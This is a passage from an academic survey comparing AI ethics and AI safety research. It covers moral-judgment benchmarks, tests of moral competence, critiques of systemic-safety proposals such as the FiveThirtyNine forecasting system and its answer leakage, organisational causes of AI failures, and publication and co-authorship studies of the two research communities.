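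Filtering for agreement, as the ETHICS team did, tends to remove contested questions. Suppose researchers keep a question only if at least four of five randomly chosen workers give the same answer. In the 60–40 community, a question would survive with the majority's label 34% of the time and with the minority's label 9% of the time. On average, about six of the ten questions would disappear, and the dataset would barely cover the issues that divide the two groups.

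The filter disadvantages smaller minorities more. If only 10% of people dissent, the majority's label would survive 92% of the time and the dissenters' label almost never. The filter removes many close disputes but keeps the majority's answer when a small group disagrees, so a model that shares that group's view scores lower.

Pluralist methods can address the aggregation argument by recording the whole distribution of answers. A model could then predict what share of people would call an act wrong, with a penalty equal to the square of its error. If the true share is 60%, a prediction of 60% receives no penalty and a prediction of 100% receives a penalty of 0.4², or 0.16, so the minority's answers affect the score. The aggregation argument therefore rules out single labels for contested questions, but not scoring in general.

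Recording disagreement still does not show which side is right. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises this problem for the Moral Machine, pointing out that a culture might place less value on members of an ethnic minority. The paper expresses doubt that any way of combining people's preferences can establish what is right.

A system that acts also has to choose one option. A car, for example, must either swerve or not. One approach, known as moral uncertainty, is to give each moral theory a probability and prefer options that do reasonably well across the theories. This can prevent a single theory from determining every choice, but somebody has to set the probabilities. *Governing AI through character*, a sociological study of Anthropic's public documents, uses the term "moral compression" for turning varied moral views into scores, labels or ranked lists. The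 format affects which disagreements can still influence the result. A percentage preserves more information than a single verdict does, but it leaves out people's reasons.

### The case against building moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to building artificial moral agents, by which they mean robots that reason morally without direct human input. They put the burden of proof on the people who want to build them:

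1. Moral machines would make new demands on society, so their developers need good reasons for making them.
2. The reasons given so far either fail or support a simpler remedy.
3. Companies should therefore not sell robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, at least until researchers have studied the issues.

One common reason for giving machines moral reasoning is that complex machines are unpredictable, which Allen, Wallach and Smit stressed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that designers can restrict where a machine operates. For example, nobody knows which move the Go-playing program AlphaGo will make next, but it can only make moves in a board game. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think it is inconsistent to call machines unpredictable and then promise that moral reasoning will make the public trust them.

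Another reason given for building moral machines is that they could refuse to help with wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car's breathalyser detects the alcohol and stops the engine from starting. It is hard to say in advance what the device should do. They also argue that machines could reason better than people about morality, as some hope, only if there were a known standard of moral truth. Even if machines did reason better, people who handed over their moral decisions might lose the skill of making them.

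Their proposal to restrict machines to safe settings is harder to apply to general-purpose language models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that people increasingly use these models as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions. Zhu and Lazar argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that highly capable systems can operate safely in open-ended settings only if they can recognise moral reasons and limit their behaviour accordingly. This contradicts the view that guards and warning lights are enough.

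Systems also embody values whether or not anyone tests for them. The breathalyser does not reason about morality, but its designers have decided that preventing drunk driving matters more than a possible emergency. LaCroix and Luccioni likewise hold that models carry the values of the people and institutions that make them. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites evidence that Delphi reflected liberal Western views, such as putting autonomy before community.

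Arguments against moral machines do not really apply to moral tests, because a test can measure what a model knows about morality without giving it a moral role. A regulator could use a poor result to keep the model out of such a role. In practice, though, tests easily become training material. Researchers used ETHICS to train both Delphi and the artificial conscience in the Jiminy Cricket games.

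### Testing competence instead of verdicts

Many moral questions have no agreed answer, so several recent proposals test how a model reasons. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize existing tests for using prepared scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. They instead assess five abilities: finding the relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgment, and noticing when information is missing, which Delphi could not do.

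Snoswell and colleagues argue that there can be no definitive answer key because reasonable people hold different moral views. They would judge a model on its reasonableness, consistency and steerability (broadly, how well people can direct it).

In a 2026 roadmap in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. The roadmap describes three obstacles to testing a model's competence: the model may imitate moral reasoning without having it, many moral and non-moral considerations interact, and a system used worldwide will have users with different values. According to UAB, a co-author's university, the researchers think competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will behave reliably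 at scale.

*MoReBench* is one existing test of reasoning. Its authors include Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety and Sydney Levine, who worked on the later versions of Delphi. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each dilemma, and an automated judge checks whether a model's analysis meets them. Models get credit for relevant considerations instead of a single verdict, but they are still graded against answers chosen in advance.

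Zhu and Lazar showed how much scores depend on that key. They found that 44% of the human-written criteria broke *MoReBench*'s own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. This increase is as large as the gap between the best and worst of seven models whose open-ended analyses they compared on 100 cases.

The models' own lists of criteria also covered more of the human-written criteria than their open-ended analyses did. The figures are percentages, weighted by importance:

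| Model | Open-ended analysis | List of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have learned most of the relevant considerations, and that the difficulty is organising them into a good argument. This fits the figures, though the lists are better evidence of knowledge than of competence.

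Other tests don't use an answer key. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) adds morally irrelevant noise to cases and checks whether a model still identifies the same moral features. For all eight models tested, the noise changed how many features they listed but had little effect on the content. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also avoids a human baseline and instead uses structural conditions drawn from value pluralism. It concludes that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment.

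Consistency tests avoid the ground-truth argument because anyone can check whether an answer stays the same. However, a model with consistently cruel values could pass them. They can reveal a lack of competence more easily than establish good values.

Researchers disagree about what "moral competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that researchers need an account of moral competence before they ask whether AI can improve people morally. The research group MINT Lab reports in *Language Model Moral Competence* that tests define competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do. Researchers could reduce the confusion by naming the particular ability they tested.

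### The same arguments against fairness metrics

LaCroix and Luccioni do not treat fairness research as a good example for ethics benchmarks. They cite a 2021 survey of gender bias research in language technology, which found that researchers often treated gender as binary, worked mainly in English and used incoherent measures.

The ground-truth argument applies equally to calling a classifier "fair", which is as much a moral claim as calling a model "ethical". A risk score's false positive rate and a model's rate of agreement with crowd workers are still facts, but they differ in importance. In the COMPAS dispute, a false positive was a person whose treatment could depend on the mistaken label, whereas a wrong answer on a moral benchmark harms nobody by itself. Fairness metrics can be useful without a settled theory of fairness because they often count events that matter to the people involved.

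The aggregation problem affects only some fairness metrics. Researchers have tried to learn the similarity measure for individual fairness from human judgments. Feffer and colleagues point out that these methods assume either a single participant or a group that can reach consensus. A minority with a different idea of who is alike could lose every dispute, as in the 60–40 example. Equal error rates do not depend on a vote in this way, although somebody still has to decide that error rates should be equal rather than some other measure.

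That decision also resembles a dilemma, because the group fairness criteria conflict. Ranking systems by one criterion would treat the choice as settled, the mistake LaCroix finds in tests based on trolley problems. Rare situations are also a problem for fairness metrics, since a lending system with equal error rates in one city may have unequal rates in another.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's distinction between a moral setting and a moral role also applies to risk scores, because equal error rates do not show that a score should influence a prison sentence.

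## Systemic safety and the charge of technical solutionism

Critics of technical solutionism question whether some tools meant to make AI safer are the right remedy, even if they work well. Systemic safety, the part of the ML safety agenda that uses machine learning to reduce hazards in a system's surroundings, is the most open to this criticism because it offers software as a remedy for weak security and poor political decisions.

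### What the 2021 agenda proposed

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in *Unsolved Problems* that a reliable model can still do harm if attackers take it over or if the institution in charge of it makes a bad decision. They compared this to nuclear weapons, which worked dependably during the Cold War but nearly caused a catastrophe several times because of misunderstandings and political turmoil.

For cybersecurity, they wanted models that detect intruders, find weaknesses in code and eventually repair them. Other models might predict the next phase of an attack. They recommended working on techniques that are clearly defensive because they feared that cheap automated attacks would give attackers an advantage.

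The second proposal was meant for political leaders and military command centres. Forecasting models would estimate the probability of events in the coming months or years. Advisory systems would point out questions that leaders had overlooked, recall similar crises and suggest options. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that leaders might rely too heavily on forecasts or take greater risks because of them. They conceded that "techno-solutionism has limitations" but did not explain what the limitations were.

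"Systemic" has other meanings in debates about AI. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers that come from the most capable general-purpose models and could have widespread effects, for example on public health, security or fundamental rights. Structural injustice, a term associated with the philosopher Iris Marion Young, means that ordinary social arrangements expose some people to deprivation or domination even if nobody breaks a rule.

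If a hospital has insecure computers, using a model to repair its software would be an example of systemic safety. A developer's duty to check whether its own model could help someone attack hospitals would concern systemic risk. A researcher who studies structural injustice might ask why hospitals in poor districts cannot afford security staff. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses "systemic safety" more narrowly than Hendrycks and colleagues did, to mean secure computing environments and trustworthy software.

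### FiveThirtyNine and the leaked answers

The Center for AI Safety later built FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting system of the kind the agenda had proposed, which ran on GPT-4o. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks, announced it in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. Given a question such as whether China will invade Taiwan by 2030, the system searched for news and opinion articles, summarised the facts and weighed reasons for and against. It then adjusted for the news's bias towards negative and sensational stories, checked its estimate and gave a final probability.

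Phan and colleagues tested the system on 177 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The answers were already known, but the system was supposed to use only information from before each event. Its accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. Phan and colleagues called this "superhuman" because crowds usually forecast better than individuals.

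Forecasters more often use the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the forecast for event *i*, and *o*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and lower scores are better.

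| Test | FiveThirtyNine | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Original 177 questions, unadjusted | 0.0999 | 0.0952 |
| Original 177 questions, adjusted | 0.0934 | 0.0952 |
| 324 other questions | 0.195 | 0.141 |

The first two rows come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by Metaculus. The adjustment is Platt scaling, which corrects a forecaster who is habitually too timid or too bold:

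$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

In a made-up example where *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. FiveThirtyNine beat the crowd only after this adjustment. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asked whether FiveThirtyNine would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted the same way. The question is fair, although FutureSearch sells AI forecasting, an interest it declared.

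The more serious objection was that the system might have had access to the answers. It used a search engine's date filter to exclude later articles. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, another version of the announcement, tried the filter on one of the test's own examples, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. The first result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. FiveThirtyNine's code checked for a tag that records updates, but the commenter doubted that such tags were reliable. Another commenter pointed out that even unaltered articles can leak information, because a search engine may rank articles higher if they turned out to be right.

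The third row of the table comes from Danny Halawi, who had built a forecasting system with Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2021 agenda. Halawi ran FiveThirtyNine's code on questions that had opened after November 2023, and the crowd did much better. He found that GPT-4o's training data extended past the October 2023 cutoff that Phan and colleagues had assumed. The data included, for example, Mike Johnson's election as speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, which was the answer to one of the Metaculus questions.

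Halawi's test removes most of the support for calling FiveThirtyNine superhuman, though it was too informal to prove that the system was worse than the crowd. Later research supports the objection about leaks. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo unreliable for such tests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* makes a general case for caution about claims that models match or exceed human forecasters. Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves suggested in 2021 that researchers test forecasting models on historical events, using only earlier data, but keeping later information out proved much harder than their suggestion implied.

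FiveThirtyNine also gave inconsistent forecasts, which leaks cannot explain. When a LessWrong user asked it whether Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030, 2040 and 2050, it answered 35%, 30% and 30%. Anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040, so the probability cannot be lower for the later date. Phan and colleagues had acknowledged that the system was not always consistent, but this is a worrying mistake for a tool that they hoped would advise policymakers.

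### Forecasting and cyberdefence in 2026

AI forecasting has improved greatly since then. *ForecastBench* (2024), which cites the 2021 agenda among earlier work on automated forecasting, introduced a benchmark of questions about the future, so the answers cannot leak. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record.

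Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.8 for the best AI systems and 68.9 for a typical superforecaster. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that did not. The best forecasters, human or AI, are therefore much better than guesswork but far from certain.

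Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result. The paper points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. It also notes that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. A leader in a secret crisis would have no market price to copy. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

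Each season, Metaculus runs a new comparison between AI and human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Individual systems also do well against the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) found that they took five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. FiveThirtyNine's makers claimed too much in 2024, but AI systems roughly matched top forecasters within two years. The political forecaster Nate Silver had expected superhuman AI forecasting to take 15 or 20 years.

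The questions in these tests are mostly about whether something will happen. A leader in a crisis also needs to know what will happen *if* the government takes a particular step. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind superforecasters.

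Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because governments do not choose their actions at random. Suppose researchers study 200 past crises, in which some governments mobilised their armies and others waited. All the numbers are invented:

| Type of crisis | Attacks after mobilising | Attacks after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
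| All | 41 of 100 (41%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

Attacks are less common when governments mobilise, in both types of crisis. But governments mobilise mostly in serious crises, so overall, attacks are almost twice as common when they mobilise. A model that learned only the bottom row would forecast accurately for a government known to have mobilised, but its forecast would badly mislead a government deciding whether to mobilise. Alexander suggests that AI systems could estimate causal effects by combining many conditional forecasts that each take more circumstances into account, but no study has yet shown how well this works.

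In cyberdefence, AI models can now find serious flaws in widely used software. This was one of the aims of the 2021 agenda, but it does not fully meet the condition that the work be clearly defensive, because attackers can use the same discoveries. Finding a flaw makes a hospital safer only if someone writes a patch and the hospital installs it before an attack. Tools that repair code or detect intruders are closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues recommended, but they also depend on staff using them properly.

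### Five traps for a crisis forecast

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, described five "traps" that researchers fall into when they treat a social problem as a property of software. They worked on fair machine learning and were criticising that field's methods. Their main example was a score that judges use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The traps also apply to a forecasting model used to advise leaders, such as one that estimates the chance that a neighbouring state will attack within two weeks.

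The *framing trap* is to leave part of the system out of the analysis. A risk score may come with a guarantee of equal treatment, but judges sometimes ignore the score, so the guarantee does not cover what happens to defendants. Similarly, if the forecasting model predicts 90% of attacks but the government acts on only half of those predictions, the government is prepared for only 45% of attacks. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal this.

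A tool can also fail when people move it to a new setting, which Selbst and colleagues call the *portability trap*. They give the example of French light bulbs and generators that did not work as planned in West Africa, partly because the engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator. A forecasting model may likewise fail in military crises if it was trained on elections and interest rates, where public information is plentiful and few people are trying to deceive it. Its overall score can hide this failure. If the model has a Brier score of 0.10 on 980 ordinary questions and 0.40 on 20 military crises, its overall score is 0.106, which looks excellent even though the model did worse in the crises than someone who always answered 50%.

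The *formalism trap* is to assume that a mathematical definition captures the whole of a social concept. For Selbst and colleagues, fairness also depends on procedure and context, and people must be able to contest what it means. Deciding how much risk a country should accept is similar. A simple rule is to mobilise if

$$p \times L > C$$

where *p* is the probability of an attack, *L* is the loss that mobilising would prevent and *C* is the cost of mobilising. Let *L* be 100 and *p* be 25%, so that the left side is 25. If the government counts only the army's costs, *C* might be 10, and it should mobilise. If it also counts the villagers whom the army would displace, *C* might be 40, and it should wait. A better forecast cannot determine whose losses belong in *C*.

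The *ripple effect trap* is to overlook how a new tool changes the people and organisations around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because it threatens their authority. In two otherwise identical hospitals, new scanners became part of a power struggle between radiologists and technicians. A crisis forecast could do more damage. If a high estimate leads a government to mobilise, a neighbouring country may feel threatened and attack first. If the mobilisation deters an attack, the warning will look like a false alarm, and leaders may ignore the next one.

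Phan and colleagues recognised some of these dangers, noting that forecasts can fulfil themselves, that people tend to trust a machine's probability too much, and that forecasting can lead people to neglect rare disasters. The last point is awkward for a field that emphasises such events. Harford adds that the work of forecasting is itself valuable because it brings experts and decision makers together to think through possible futures. A leader who receives a number within seconds misses that discussion.

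The *solutionism trap* is forgetting that the best remedy may not involve new technology. Selbst and colleagues object that designers who start from a tool and gradually consider more of its context never ask whether they should build it. In the Cold War cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, misunderstanding between governments was a large part of the danger. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963. In the next crisis, a reliable way to talk to the other side, or a rule that slows the decision to launch, may help more than a better prediction of the other side's actions.

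Selbst and colleagues recommended that designers include at least one social element along with the technical one, but did not expect them to model the whole of society. For the forecasting model, researchers could run simulated crises, give the forecasts to a random half of the participating officials, and compare the two groups' decisions. The 2021 agenda includes warnings about over-reliance and risk-taking, but its suggested test for forecasting models measures only the accuracy of their predictions.

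### Failures that began in organisations

Raji and Dobbe examined real failures that illustrate accident problems from the 2016 agenda, not the 2021 proposals on systemic safety. Their paper predates those proposals, as the bibliography of Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) dates it to a 2020 workshop.

Their first problem was safe exploration, which means letting a system learn without causing harm. Besides the Uber crash in Tempe, they examined a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time but did not. The National Transportation Safety Board cited overreliance on the automation and criticised how the car checked the driver's attention. In the Uber case, the test driver had been looking at a phone. Both companies had a human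 safeguard, which failed because people did not use it as intended.

Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. A lawsuit claimed that the contest exposed customers' private viewing records. The harm came from the company's decision to release data, not from the recommendation models. Customers had some power to object because US law gives video records unusually strong protection. Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have compromised without that protection, and noted that screen addiction, against which users have less legal protection, had not changed companies' decisions much.

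The third problem was scalable oversight, the difficulty of judging a system's behaviour often enough. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. Privacy rules kept the developers from using patient records, so the system relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. In 2018, regulators approved a new drug for tumours with a particular genetic mutation after results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

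Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety researchers focus too much on what the developer controls, such as the reward or the training data. They wanted more attention to engineering practice and more testing of theories against real cases. They also wanted the people a system affects to have a say in its safety requirements and a real way to object. Pedestrians in Tempe, for example, had not agreed to take part in Uber's road test, and a design that perfectly matched the company's intentions would not have changed that.

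The evidence for organisational causes is strongest in the Uber case, where the official investigators reached that conclusion themselves. The Watson case is more mixed because it depended heavily on the choice of data, which is a technical matter as well as an organisational one. IBM's genomics project did better because its data suited machine learning. The evidence that giving affected people a greater say would have prevented harm is weaker still, since none of the cases includes a comparison in which they had one. However, these people bear the risk, which is a separate reason to give them a say.

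Dobbe's later work draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers and regulators. Nancy Leveson, one of its leading researchers, describes safety as a control problem. Each controller, whether a person or a machine, needs accurate feedback about what it controls and the power to correct it. An accident can therefore happen even if every component meets its specification. In the Uber case, feedback about drivers was available, but the managers who should have acted on it seldom looked at it.

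In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe applied this approach to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks. Dobbe welcomed its mention of system safety but thought technical ideas still dominated the field. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) likewise draws lessons for responsible AI from disasters in other fields, and cites Leveson's work extensively.

### Replies and the limits of cases

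One defence of the 2021 agenda is that researchers should use the skills they have. A machine learning researcher can probably do more good by improving the detection of cyberattacks than by drafting legislation. The agenda also calls for policy work, which is a good answer to the charge that Hendrycks and colleagues thought technology was sufficient. Neither point shows that building an advisory system for generals is the best use of those skills.

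Technical tools can also strengthen institutions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that systemic safety might come to include tools that help regulators audit AI systems. Such tools would give an outside body more power over developers, which is close to what Raji and Dobbe want. A forecasting tool for leaders, by contrast, mainly helps people who already have power. Affected people hardly appear in the agenda's proposal for forecasting tools, beyond a suggestion that future advisory systems might "identify stakeholders", which is a poor substitute for letting those people object.

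Hendrycks and colleagues also considered the role of organisations in safety. They attributed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, to competitive pressure and shortcuts on safety, and they expected that dangerous AI systems might need operators as careful as those of nuclear power plants. They described different lines of safety research as layers of protection, so that one layer may stop a hazard that another misses.

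Safeguards protect best when they fail independently. Two safeguards that each fail one time in ten will both fail only one time in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but may both fail nearly one time in ten if the same careless management disables them. At Uber, the driver and the managers were both supposed to catch what the software missed, and a poor safety culture weakened both safeguards. Adding another technical safeguard in such a company would help less than one would expect from testing it alone.

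Better technical work could still have helped in the Uber case. If the software had identified the pedestrian, she might have survived despite the poor management. An accident can have several causes, and removing any one of them may be enough to prevent it.

A careful case study can establish that a particular cause contributed to a failure, but not how common that cause is. Suppose nine out of ten failed projects had weak oversight. If nine out of ten successful projects did too, weak oversight would not help tell failures from successes. If only three out of ten successful projects did, it would be three times as common among the failures. Raji and Dobbe examined only a handful of cases, chosen to fit problems on an existing list, so their paper cannot show which of these is true.

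Earlier lists of AI failures were incomplete and reflected their compilers' own views, so *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, with more than 1,000 reports of safety, fairness and other failures. Researchers can use it to find kinds of failure they had not considered. But it contains only failures that someone noticed and reported, so researchers would also need records of similar systems that did not fail to estimate how much a safeguard reduces risk.

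## What publication and interview studies show about the two communities

Counts of papers and co-authors can show how common a pattern is, which case studies cannot. Two studies have measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers discuss each other's work or write together, and others have studied the researchers themselves. All of these studies cover AI safety broadly, not just ML safety.

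### Scoring 3,555 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were all those published at FAccT and AIES, a similar conference, from 2018, when both began. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they started with the peer-reviewed papers gathered for their 2025 review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and added work from 35 research organisations and from individual researchers. The collection ends in July 2025.

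One classification distinguishes four ways a paper from one field can relate to the other. Radical confrontation tries to discredit the other field. Disengagement avoids it. Compartmentalized coexistence covers both fields' concerns without discussing their disagreements. Critical bridging discusses the disagreements and looks for common ground.

To sort the papers, the researchers had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, give each one two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions. Integration is how far it brings both fields' concerns into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high. The results leave out 19 papers with no full text online:

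| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the model's decisions by hand: all 172 papers that it had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

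$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is how often two raters agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of papers and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.5. The first comparison gave 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The lower figures are the better guide to independent agreement, because the higher ones partly measure how persuasive the model's explanations were.

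The sample of 100 disengaged papers is also too small to rule out many misclassified ones. Even if the model had been right about all 100, as many as 3% of all the disengaged papers could still be in the wrong group, or about 100 papers, compared with 163 in the three rarer modes combined.

### Disengagement and confrontation

The researchers define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot show that anyone refused to do so. The safety collection includes *Consistency Models*, on a fast method of generating images, and *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*. Their topics gave little reason to discuss AI ethics. Many disengaged papers also mention the other field in passing. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers refer to the other field at least once.

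The scoring rules also give no credit for working on the other field's topics. A safety paper that covers fairness gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses what fairness researchers think or how the fields are related. The 95.4% figure therefore shows only that few papers discuss the divide, and doesn't measure how many draw on both fields.

Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (26 papers versus 6), a statistically significant difference. These ethics papers typically argue that fears of losing control of AI assume systems that work far better than real ones, or distract from present harm. Part of the gap may come from the choice of papers, since FAccT and AIES publish a lot of legal and social criticism, while the safety collection is mostly technical.

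One of the confrontational safety papers rejected machine ethics itself. It argued that no one needs machines that are full ethical agents, in Moor's term, and that "we need our machines to be inherently stable and safe". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had already made much the same argument from outside the safety field.

The low numbers contrast with what people have said about the two communities. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just started working on safety at OpenAI and had learned that the communities "despise each other". Research papers are poor evidence of how much contempt exists, because reviewers tend to remove it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may not reflect arguments on social media and forums such as LessWrong.

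### Moral reasoning in bridging and confronting papers

One of the researchers also labelled every paper by topic from its title and abstract, with up to three detailed topics per paper. These labels allow a direct look at whether work on morality goes with cooperation or conflict:

| Topic | Bridging papers (of 59) | Confronting papers (of 32) | Disengaged papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative and moral reasoning | 18 (30.5%) | 10 (31.25%) | 9.9% |
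| Reward modelling and learning | 15 (25.4%) | 12 (37.5%) | 10.1% |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, as a risk | 28 (47.5%) | 16 (50.0%) | 35.4% |
| Robustness and resilience to attack | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |

Reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people want, overlaps with value learning. Both reward modelling and moral reasoning are much more common in papers that engage with the other field, whether in a friendly way (bridging) or a hostile one (confronting). According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the bridging papers apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should learn. The confronting papers criticise this use of safety methods, for instance by doubting that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

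The samples are small, so the 95% intervals for moral reasoning are wide, at about 20% to 43% in bridging papers and about 18% to 49% in confronting papers. Both intervals are still well above 9.9%, so the link between moral reasoning and engagement is probably real.

Among engaged papers, those on moral reasoning bridge about as often (18 of 28, or 64%) as those on other topics (41 of 63, or 65%). With so few papers, this comparison could have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. A different language model separately analysed the full texts, with a similar result. The misalignment of AI with human values was a central subject in 34% of bridging papers and 38% of confronting ones.

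Roughly nine in ten papers on moral reasoning don't engage with the divide. These papers, about 333 in total, make up 9.9% of all disengaged papers. The moral reasoning category is much wider than machine ethics. Its largest part, with 114 labels, is the elicitation of people's preferences and values, and it also includes cross-cultural ethics and norms for robots. Moral dilemmas, the part closest to moral-judgment datasets, received 50 labels.

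None of the engaged papers covered robustness. If they had covered it as often as disengaged papers do, there would have been about 12 such papers in the bridging group and 6 in the confronting group. Robustness was the first of the four areas in the 2021 agenda, so a large part of ML safety apparently has almost no recorded discussion with AI ethics. This may be because researchers reporting a new defence against attacks have little reason to discuss another field's positions, which are hard to avoid when writing about whose values to teach a machine.

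There is a similar but smaller gap for fairness. Engaged papers name discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged ones do, but fewer of them contribute methods for measuring or reducing it (18% to 25% of engaged papers, compared with 30% of disengaged ones). These differences are not significant after correction for the number of tests. The pattern resembles the 2021 agenda, in which Hendrycks and colleagues named fairness as a value but did not use fairness research in the passage on value learning.

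### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship, which requires more contact than a citation does. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both, as 9.5% did. They labeled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

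Among authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of co-author links stay within one community. They give 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone. These numbers fit together only if the calculation leaves out mixed authors. Let *S* be the number of links between two safety authors, *E* the number between two ethics authors and *C* the number that cross between the fields. Then

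$$\frac{S}{S+C} = 0.735, \qquad \frac{E}{E+C} = 0.682$$

so *S* is 2.77*C* and *E* is 2.14*C*. The share of links within a community is

$$\frac{S+E}{S+E+C} = \frac{4.92}{5.92} = 0.831$$

which is exactly the published figure. Links to mixed authors do not appear anywhere in it.

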